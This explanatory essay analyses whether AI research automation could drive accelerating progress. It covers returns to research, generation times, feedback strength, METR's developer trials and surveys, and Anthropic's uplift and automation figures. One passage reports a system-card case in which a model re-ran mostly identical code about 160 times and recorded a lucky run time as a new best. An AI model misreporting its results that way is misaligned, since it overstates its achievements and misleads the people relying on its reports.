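Training time is the only part of this loop with a published trend. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Longer runs let developers use more compute without buying more chips, and they account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, because anything longer makes no economic sense. Frontier systems should reach that limit in about 2027.

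A simplified calculation shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose a laboratory needs a model by a certain date and keeps the same methods throughout the run. Starting earlier gives it more training time but commits it to older methods. If L is the length of the run and g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the effective compute accumulated by the deadline is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. If efficiency triples every year, g is 1.10 and the best length is 11 months. If it grows ninefold a year, the best length is five and a half months. So if AI speeds up research, laboratories have a reason to use shorter runs.

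### Retraining from scratch

Many improvements, such as a new architecture, require training a model from scratch, which sets a minimum generation time. Even if AI researchers could design the successor in an afternoon, it could not help them until its training run finished. Improvements to the later stages of training can avoid this wait because they start from an existing model.

Better algorithms can reduce the minimum time a round takes. The length of a training run in days equals the effective compute it needs, divided by the product of algorithmic efficiency and the computing the chips do per day. A laboratory that doubles its efficiency can train a better model in the same time, reach the same level in half the time, or do some of each. The table assumes that efficiency doubles every round, the chips stay the same and the first run takes 90 days.

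| Effective compute from one round to the next | First run | Second run | Third run | Fourth run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Rises by half | 90 days | 68 days | 51 days | 38 days |
| Stays the same | 90 days | 45 days | 23 days | 11 days |

In the top row, each model gets the full benefit of the new algorithms, and the rounds stay the same length. The rounds get much shorter in the bottom row, but training adds no capability. A forecast that doubles capability-relevant compute every round and also halves the training time counts the same efficiency gain twice.

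Each round also includes safety tests and preparation. If these take 30 days every time, the generation times in the middle row are 120, 98, 81 and 68 days. By the fourth round, training time has fallen by 58 percent but generation time by only 43 percent.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered this route in a 2025 report for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. They looked at AI systems that adjust their own design and training process so that the next generation trains and runs slightly faster. If these gains could continue forever, the generation time would keep shrinking towards zero. Eth and Davidson don't claim that the gains could continue forever, and Ord expects the generation time to settle at a limit that further research cannot reduce.

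### Generation time and doubling time

Forecasters who have a figure for how fast capability doubles sometimes treat it as the length of a round. The two are related by

doubling time = generation time / log₂(gain per round)

where the gain is the factor by which one round multiplies capability. Ord's example is a loop that takes one second and doubles its input, compared with one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Both have a doubling time of one second, but their generation times differ by a factor of two.

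The doubling time can also change while the generation time stays fixed. Suppose every round takes six months, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time then falls from six months to three and then to one and a half. Whether growth comes from larger gains or from shorter rounds affects how far it can accelerate, as running the loop forward in time will show.

Trends in benchmark scores give doubling times but not generation times. Calculating generation times requires knowing when each model began to help with research and when its successor took over, and laboratories do not publish these dates. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

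## Estimating the gain from a unit of research

A laboratory that triples its research effort every year might see algorithmic efficiency (A) grow tenfold a year or hardly at all. The growth rate depends on how quickly good ideas run out and how much the researchers duplicate each other's work. Economists combine both effects into one number, the returns to research (r), which is the number of doublings of A that one doubling of research effort sustains.

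### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard equation in 1995 to explain productivity growth in a whole economy. Others have since applied it to chips, farming, medicine and software. With R for research effort, it reads

g(A) = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here g(A) is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and θ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as much research at a given moment brings twice the growth. λ is usually lower, because teams working at the same time often try the same idea, or would have done better to wait for each other's results. A review of published estimates, cited in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), found that the gains from adding more effort diminish fairly strongly.

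The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. For a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so growth stays steady forever if β is zero and keeps slowing if β is positive.

Suppose λ and β are both 0.5. Doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Once A has doubled, the growth rate has fallen by the same factor and is back where it started, so one doubling of effort paid for one doubling of A. If β is only 0.25, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 1.19, and A has to double twice before the boost is gone. The returns to research are therefore

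r = λ / β

which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

Many papers treat r = 1 as the threshold for acceleration because, if AI did all the research and research effort rose in exact proportion to A, the equation would become g(A) = θ × A^(λ − β). Growth would then speed up whenever λ was larger than β. But a one percent gain in efficiency may raise research effort by more or less than one percent, so the loop strength includes two factors besides r.

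### Reading r from two growth rates

Estimating λ and β separately takes a lot of data, but r alone can come from two growth rates. Taking logarithms of both sides of the Jones equation and looking at how they change over time gives

percentage change in g(A) per year = λ × g(R) − β × g(A)

When A grows at a steady rate, the left side is zero. Then λ × g(R) equals β × g(A), and rearranging gives

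r = g(A) / g(R)

r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, with both rates expressed as natural logarithms. If efficiency grows ninefold a year while effort triples, r is ln 9 / ln 3, or 2.

Growth tends towards this steady state. When A grows faster than r × g(R), the right side of the equation is negative and growth slows; when A grows more slowly, growth speeds up. But this adjustment can take years, and the ratio is a wrong estimate until it is complete.

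Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so the true r is 1, and effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year. Effort then starts to quadruple every year. In the first year, efficiency (A) grows only 3.2-fold, and the ratio is 0.84. Someone who relied on that year alone would conclude that research had become less rewarding, when efficiency had not yet caught up. AI laboratories may be in this position now, since they have recently been adding AI researchers very quickly.

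### Evidence from other fields

In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used the equation to test whether ideas are getting harder to find. They found that ideas were getting harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress took more and more researchers. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated r at about 0.32. Dividing annual productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 (1.41 percent) by annual growth in research effort (5.15 percent) gives a similar figure of about 0.27.

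Returns to research have been much higher in other technologies. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts r for computer chips at about 5. Chip research also needed more and more effort, so β was positive there too, but each doubling of effort still produced roughly five doublings of performance.

Erdil and colleagues re-examined the American data and found that research effort and productivity had risen very closely together, with a correlation of 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect on productivity. If we assume on other grounds that λ is above zero, r is about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06.

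They also compared four ways of estimating r:

- The naive method divides one growth rate by the other.
- Linear regression fits an approximate version of the Jones equation, but it needs frequent measurements and an A that never falls.
- Maximum likelihood adds random shocks to the equation and finds the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable.
- Bayesian estimation starts from a wide range of possible values and narrows it using the data, even if there is only one observation.

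The best software data came from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. Erdil and colleagues estimated its efficiency from its playing strength, counting about 99 Elo points as one doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project completed per day. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the naive method gives an r of 2.4, but maximum likelihood gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

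The gap arises because Stockfish was far from steady growth. With the fitted values of 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, the equation implies that a growth rate of 55 percent should have been falling by about 17 percent a year. The naive method treats that temporary growth rate as permanent. Even the lower estimate has a weakness, because volunteers may run more tests when the program is improving quickly. Progress would then drive effort, as well as effort driving progress.

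For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one overall rate of progress each, so they used the Bayesian method.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Naive r | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which solve logic puzzles | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
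| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it is based on the weakest evidence. Its two-year doubling time comes from a paper's remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting the people who had published on each subject, but r can change a great deal depending on who is counted. Suppose efficiency doubles every year in a young field. If the number of specialists also doubles every year, r is 1. If a forecaster instead counts everyone in the wider discipline, which grows by 20 percent a year, r is 3.8. Counting people also leaves out the growth in computing power for experiments, which may have produced some of the gains credited to researchers.

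### Estimates for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the same approach to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), comparing the growth of AI software efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers. Estimates of efficiency growth varied widely. The computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months, while for a system that plays the video game Dota it had halved every 25 days, though over a much shorter period.

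They gave the most weight to language models, for which they had two figures. Training efficiency had doubled about every eight months, but this left out gains from post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run. The cost of running a model of fixed quality had halved about every four months, but part of that came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of six months, midway between the two, which is fourfold growth a year.

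Eth and Davidson concluded that software was probably improving faster than its research workforce was growing. According to Forethought's note on acceleration, they considered an r between 0.5 and 2 reasonable after allowing for limited computing power for experiments. Forethought's own estimate in the note is around 1, "possibly slightly higher".

Davidson and Tom Houlden made a more detailed estimate about four months later, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagined a company whose AI does all the research while its stock of chips stays fixed. They started from the estimate for computer vision and adjusted it in five steps.

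| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training methods make AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get easy gains from each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Ideas become scarcer by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

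The steps rest on different kinds of evidence. For the first, Davidson and Houlden chose to multiply r by 2, which lies between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. The third step is largely a judgement. The fourth uses the ratio of two published doubling times for image recognition, 9 months and 16 months. Together the upward steps multiply r by about 2.9 and the downward steps divide it by about 3.3, so r ends up close to its starting value. A modest change to any one step could move r to the other side of 1.

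Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They spread probability evenly across the range on a log scale, which puts 58 percent of it above 1. Their estimate of a 60 percent chance of initial acceleration essentially comes from this calculation. The estimate therefore depends on the width and centre of a range they chose by judgement, and is no firmer than the steps in the table.

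Their r also differs from the λ / β of the Jones equation because it counts only the return to cognitive labour, with computing power held fixed. Their central values are a λ of 0.6, a β of 0.25 and a labour share of 0.5 in research effort. Multiplying λ by the labour share and dividing by β gives an r of 1.2. If labour and computing power for experiments both doubled, the same values would give an r of 2.4.

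The other difference is how they define a doubling of software. Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement in capability into the number of extra AI researchers that would speed up progress by the same amount. Their figure of 1.2 therefore already includes the feedback from better AI to more research, and multiplying it by a separate feedback strength would count that effect twice.

In their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues measure efficiency in training compute, include experiments and AI researchers in research effort, and use separate terms for capability and feedback. With efficiency and effort both tripling every year, they get an r of 1. They regard this as a rough estimate for steady growth and list measuring r outside steady growth as future work.

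### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

The estimate of 1 depends on which figure for algorithmic progress a forecaster uses. Forecasters have to infer algorithmic efficiency, much as economists infer productivity, and such estimates can differ widely. Erdil and colleagues point out that estimates of China's productivity growth from 1978 to 2004 range from about zero to 3.6 percent a year, depending on the data and methods used. Published estimates of algorithmic progress in AI vary just as much.

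Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining falls by two thirds each year. They based this on how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. Cunningham and colleagues used this estimate in their calculation. Eth and Davidson's eight-month doubling time also comes from it, and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If effort triples every year, that interval alone allows an r anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

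Two other estimates cover the whole process of building a model, including post-training. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold growth a year. In February 2026, Ho estimated tenfold growth a year, more than three times his earlier figure for pretraining alone. The training compute of recent models is uncertain, and if outsiders underestimate it, some of the gain from compute will look like algorithmic progress.

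The highest estimate comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. In December 2025 the team estimated that the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This fall is called catch-up progress.

| Estimate | What it measures | Growth per year | r if effort triples |
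|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | The whole process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho, 2026 | The whole process | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| MIRI's team, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2.5 to 3.7 |

The choice between 3-fold and 10-fold matters a great deal, because an r of 2.1 would roughly halve the feedback that self-sustaining acceleration requires.

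The two sides of the ratio should cover the same work. Dividing progress in pretraining by the growth of all research effort counts the effort of post-training researchers but not their gains, so an r of 1.0 is probably too low if those gains were large. The catch-up figure has the opposite fault, because a developer trying to match an existing model can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers. Some of the follower's progress therefore comes from the leader's research, which the follower's effort does not include. This makes the bottom row of the table a poor guide to what a leading laboratory would get from more research.

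Both growth rates should also come from the same years. Cunningham and colleagues leave the recent surge in AI researchers out of their measure of effort, partly because the estimate of 3-fold progress dates from 2024. Anyone who uses Ho's 2026 figure needs a newer figure for effort too. Tenfold progress gives an r of 1.7 if effort now quadruples every year, and 2.4 if effort grows only 2.6-fold.

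The GPT-2 record, which runs up to 2026, gives a lower result. The compute required fell 700-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. With effort tripling each year, that gives an r of 0.85. But this record follows one old and fairly weak level of performance, and there is evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, which suggests that the record understates progress at the frontier.

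Davidson and Houlden also give a tenfold figure, but they use it for the yearly growth in effective compute used in AI development, and they credit half of that progress to software. Since growth multiplies, half of a tenfold rise is about 3.2-fold, close to the 2024 estimate. In their simulation, however, they assume that software has been doubling every three months, or growing 16-fold a year, because they measure it in equivalent AI researchers.

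### Apple-picking and bursts of easy gains

All these estimates assume that research effort is one quantity, whether it comes from people or machines. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) question this assumption in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, but people still have to pick the rest, and a second robot of the same height adds very little.

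The model formalises an observation by Andrej Karpathy, the mathematician Terence Tao and others that AI can now contribute to research on its own, but mostly by finding the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty expect an agent to make a lot of progress on an algorithm that only people have worked on, and much less on one that agents have already worked on. Even if one agent is as good as one person, adding a second agent helps less than adding a second person. From a loose reading of the evidence, they estimate that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem by about as much as a professional could in a month, before needing a stronger model or better supporting software to get any further.

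A new generation of agents therefore brings a burst of progress, but the gains come from a limited supply of ideas, some of which people would have found later anyway. Some improvements also have a fixed ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that is 50 percent efficient, which can become at most twice as efficient.

Such a burst can distort an estimate of r. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, effort triples every year, and the true r stays at 1. At the end of the second year, new agents find a set of easy improvements that immediately doubles A.

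| Year | Growth of A | Growth of effort | Apparent r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0-fold | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6.0-fold | 3-fold | 1.63 |
| 3 | 2.3-fold | 3-fold | 0.76 |
| 4 | 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.84 |

A forecaster who measured r in the second year would get 1.63 and might predict a runaway acceleration, while one who measured it in the third year would get 0.76 and might conclude that AI research was running out of ideas. Over all four years, r is 1.06, which is close to the true value.

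Stockfish had a burst like this in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions and its efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues chose a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps, but jumps of that size were uncommon when they simulated the program's history with the fitted model. It is hard to estimate how often to expect such jumps from a record that contains only one.

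If each new model can make discoveries that the last one could not, progress may regularly come in bursts. In that case the right growth rate is an average over several generations of models, and the important questions are how large the bursts are and how often they come. Buying more copies of the same agent would help much less than waiting for a better one. Between bursts, an index of research effort that counts spending on agents like any other input would rise quickly while A did not, so the measured r would be too low in those years.

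Davidson and Houlden note that if fully automated research could speed up software progress 30-fold, earlier and weaker AI might already have sped it up tenfold and used up many of the easy ideas. The r relevant to a takeoff would then be lower than the r measured before the weaker AI arrived. They allow for this in a version of their model where automation arrives gradually.

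## Estimating how much each system speeds up work on its successor

Besides the returns to research, a model of takeoff needs the feedback strength, meaning how strongly improvements in AI increase research effort. Two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say in a note for METR that the effect of better models on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain relationship in their model.

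Capability is defined as e^ECI, so each additional ECI point adds one to its natural logarithm. A feedback strength of 0.05 therefore means that each ECI point raises research effort by about 5 percent.

Most published figures instead measure uplift, which is how many times more work researchers get done with AI than without it, but a model of rounds needs the effect of one more step. Suppose two laboratories each adopt an AI system five ECI points better than their last. Uplift might rise from 3 to 3.1 at the first laboratory and from 1.5 to 2 at the second, so each point adds about 0.7 percent at the first and about 6 percent at the second. The first laboratory has the higher uplift, but the second gains almost nine times as much from each point.

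Uplift also covers only the work people do. Research effort includes experiments, which need chips, so it does not double when researchers get twice as much done on the same number of chips.

### Two routes to feedback strength

Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways to estimate feedback strength. One is to measure directly how much AI accelerates research from start to finish. The other is to calculate it from a laboratory's spending, treating the AI workers as a labour force with a size and a quality:

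effective AI labour = K × C^γ

K is the compute that runs the AI workers, C is their capability, and γ (gamma) sets how many extra workers a gain in capability is worth. Cunningham and colleagues take γ to be between 0.15 and 0.3, based on a 2023 study of how developers can trade training compute against the compute they use to run a model. One more ECI point is then worth as much as running 16 to 35 percent more copies of the old model.

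If capability rises by one percent, effective AI labour rises by γ percent. If effective AI labour rises by one percent, research effort rises by S(K) percent, where S(K) is the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers. This second step uses the same assumption as before, that laboratories minimise costs. Multiplying the two gives

feedback strength = γ × S(K)

| Share of research spending that runs AI workers | Feedback strength |
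|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0015 to 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.015 to 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.075 to 0.15 |

No laboratory publishes S(K). The closest published figure is from OpenAI, which reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference. By this method, feedback strength grows in proportion to S(K), so it may also have grown nearly 100-fold, but its starting value is unknown. If the coding inference share rose from 0.05 to 5 percent of research compute, and compute makes up 70 percent of research spending, S(K) would now be 3.5 percent. With a γ of 0.2, feedback strength would have risen from 0.00007 to 0.007, which is still less than 1 percent per ECI point.

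The speed of the change is also a reason to doubt the method. A company that multiplies a budget line by 100 in half a year was probably spending too little on it at the start, and may still be. In that case S(K) understates how much the AI workers contribute. The estimate of γ is also weak, because it is one study's result divided by another's, and the two studies used different tasks and different generations of models. Finally, the formula treats one good worker as equal to some number of worse ones. If a new model can solve problems that no number of old copies could, the formula's result is too low.

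### Timing developers with and without AI

The best-designed direct evidence comes from two randomised trials by METR (2026). Open-source programmers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest.

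METR began the second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. These central estimates correspond to working about 1.22 times and 1.04 times as fast.

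METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before turned the study down because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long any one task had taken.

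Comparing the two trials comes closer to measuring feedback strength, because both compared AI-assisted work with work done without AI. With AI, the original group went from taking 19 percent longer to taking 18 percent less time, so their speed relative to unassisted work rose by a factor of about 1.45 over some months. The direction of this change is believable, but the estimate of its size is unreliable because the intervals overlap, only some of the first group returned, and the developers chose their tasks differently the second time.

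### What technical workers report

Surveys don't require finding people willing to give up AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked how much more valuable AI made their work, the median answers were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

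Speed and value differ because people change what they do once AI makes a task faster. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 10 percent of the week building small websites, a task AI makes 30 times as fast, and the rest on work AI doesn't affect. Doing all of that week's work without AI would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 weeks, so the academic appears to work 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would never have built the websites without AI, and the research has hardly benefited from them.

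METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. It also asked what fraction of the value they could have delivered without AI. These fractions should have been roughly the inverse of the answers in months, but they were not, which suggests that people find it hard to imagine working without AI.

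Several signs suggest that the answers are too high. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views about AI.

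People's estimates of how much AI speeds them up can also be too low. They can miss valuable work that people would never have attempted without AI, and they leave out research that agents do on their own and changes in how a company organises its work. But the only comparison METR knows of between a survey and an experiment on the same people showed a large overestimate, so the reported figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

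Consistent exaggeration does not bias estimates of feedback strength. If people always report 1.4 times the true uplift, the ratio between two years is still correct. METR's respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, a 1.54-fold rise. If the models they used gained between 10 and 15 ECI points over that year, the multiplier rose by 2.9 to 4.4 percent per point. The 2025 figure relies on respondents' memory, but both figures come from the same people answering the same question.

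### The fourfold uplift at Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic had asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI. Answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. METR describes the survey as a poll of 130 people on the company's Slack.

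Anthropic estimated that the overall rate of progress had risen less than twofold, not fourfold, because testing ideas also takes compute. When it checked claims that the model had made major discoveries on its own, it found them overstated. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, and in others it was unclear who deserved the credit. Of 18 staff Anthropic surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three more months of work on its supporting software.

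In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that an earlier survey cited there gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It pointed to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting people to judge these quantities accurately.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside the company knows what the figure of 4 means. It could mean any of these:

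- The company would do equally well if all its staff worked four times as fast at everything, meetings included, but had no AI.
- It would do equally well with four times as many staff and no AI, which is a much smaller benefit, because extra people are less useful than faster ones.
- Last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, which counts tasks that people did only because AI made them cheap.

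Redwood Research's own guess, which it describes as imprecise, is an uplift of about 1.55 in the first of these senses.

Redwood Research gives labour a weight of 0.55 in algorithmic research and experiments a weight of 0.45. With the same chips, a fourfold uplift in labour then speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. About two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast.

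On these assumptions, an uplift of 5.3 would double the overall rate of progress. Anthropic thinks doubling it would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times the one it observed. Under Redwood Research's other assumptions, an uplift of 40 doubles the rate only if labour has a weight of about 0.25. The two organisations therefore disagree about how much researchers matter relative to experiments, as well as about uplift. Anthropic has not published the model behind its estimate.

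Anthropic also looked for acceleration in the results, using its own version of ECI. The score rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the latest period as before, depending on where the company put the break between periods. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that human research had produced the gains it could identify. It cannot publish the details, so outsiders have to take this conclusion largely on trust.

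Timing also complicates the comparison. Earlier models contributed to the progress that led to Mythos Preview, and the uplift from Mythos Preview should appear in its successors. Matching a model's uplift to the progress that produced that model therefore reverses cause and effect.

### From uplift to a rate per ECI point

Cunningham and colleagues convert the fourfold uplift into a rate per ECI point. Their starting point is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code. Estimates of uplift varied at that time, but none showed conclusively that AI was helping engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher. If uplift rose from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, each point multiplied it by

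4^(1/16) = 1.09

which is about 9 percent a point, compared with the 15 percent or so that they calculate self-sustaining acceleration would need. If uplift only reached 2, the result is 4.4 percent.

The table shows how this figure changes with the uplift at each end. The last column converts the gain in people's work into a gain in research effort by giving staff a weight of 30 percent, roughly their share of spending at Z.ai and MiniMax.

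| Uplift at the start | Uplift 16 points later | Rise in people's work per point | Rise in research effort per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| 1.3 | 4 | 7.3% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1.55 | 2.8% | 0.8% |

The top row starts at 1, which fits the evidence from METR's 2025 trial, but ends at 4, which comes from a survey. If surveys exaggerate, all of the exaggeration counts as growth. The second row starts instead at 1.3, the value METR's respondents remembered for March 2025, although they were not Anthropic staff. The models also differ, because the fourfold figure is for Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview were 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the top row would give 7.2 percent.

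The last column depends on the weight given to labour. If Redwood Research's 0.55 replaces 0.3, the top row becomes 4.9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the 9 percent without such a weight, though they say that research output rises by less than people's own productivity. They also think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. The 9 percent is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the average over those 16 points.

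However, the recent rate may be higher than the average. If uplift went from 1 to 2 over the first 12 points and from 2 to 4 over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but each of the last four points would have added 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback strength to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A forecaster needs the rate for the newest models and cannot get it from two measurements 16 points apart.

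### Code written and tasks led

AI companies also publish figures on how much of the work AI does. These figures are easier to collect than measurements of uplift but harder to convert into estimates of research effort.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. A researcher who spends 40 percent of the week writing code could do 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as much work if AI reduced that time to nothing. If checking the extra code then took up 15 percent of the old week, that would fall to about 1.33 times. The amount of code could still grow without limit. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly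 eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its work using Slack messages and other internal records.

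Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the earlier figure as 1 percent in March, which makes little difference to the trend. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

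The 26 percent figure is compatible with very different gains. If Claude took over 26 percent of the work that people used to do, and supervising it took no time, people could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much as before. If Claude also sped up the work that people still led, the gain would be larger. But if people did the same 100 jobs as before and Claude led 35 new ones that nobody had previously thought worth doing, Claude would still lead about 26 percent of the jobs (35 of 135), and people's own output would not have changed. The index shows a rapid change in how Anthropic works, but it doesn't give a value for feedback strength.

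Even a real gain on one part of research may not carry over to the whole. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many scores at once. He also doubts that people can direct ever more agents. He thinks a researcher can gain a lot from three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks every day. He argues from experience of training models and offers no measurements, but his view fits METR's finding that agents in the NanoGPT speedrun made little further progress with larger budgets.

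Some of the agents' apparent gains are not real either. In one case from the Mythos Preview system card, a user asked the model to make a program faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded an unusually lucky run time as a new best. Counting experiments would therefore overstate how much the model achieved.

Tests of research judgement come closer to measuring how much a system speeds up work on its successor. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Favaro and Clark of AI research decisions made by people and by Claude. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. An outside partner of Anthropic also gave two successive models the same unpublished machine-learning problem. Claude Opus 4.6 found two of the five key insights, and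 Mythos Preview found four, which the partner estimated would take an experienced engineer between several days and a week. This test shows progress between models, but it doesn't show how much more a laboratory gets done, because it used a single problem with quick, clear feedback and the model worked alone.

### A trial of successive models

Cunningham and colleagues say the ideal evidence would be a randomised trial of the productivity benefits of extra capability. Whenever a laboratory had a new model ready, it could randomly assign half its research teams to that model and leave the others with the previous one, keeping staff and chips the same. After a few months, reviewers who did not know which teams had used which model would check how much each team had improved algorithmic efficiency. If the new model scored two ECI points higher and its teams achieved 10 percent more, feedback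 strength would be ln 1.1 / 2, or about 0.048.

Because everyone in such a trial would have a capable AI system, the laboratory could avoid the refusals that damaged METR's second study. Teams would also choose their own tasks, so the result would include how a better model changes what people work on. All teams would need the same chips, because a laboratory that gave its best model and its best hardware to the same teams could not separate the two effects. Teams would also have to keep their discoveries to themselves during the trial, or the improvements would spread to the comparison group.

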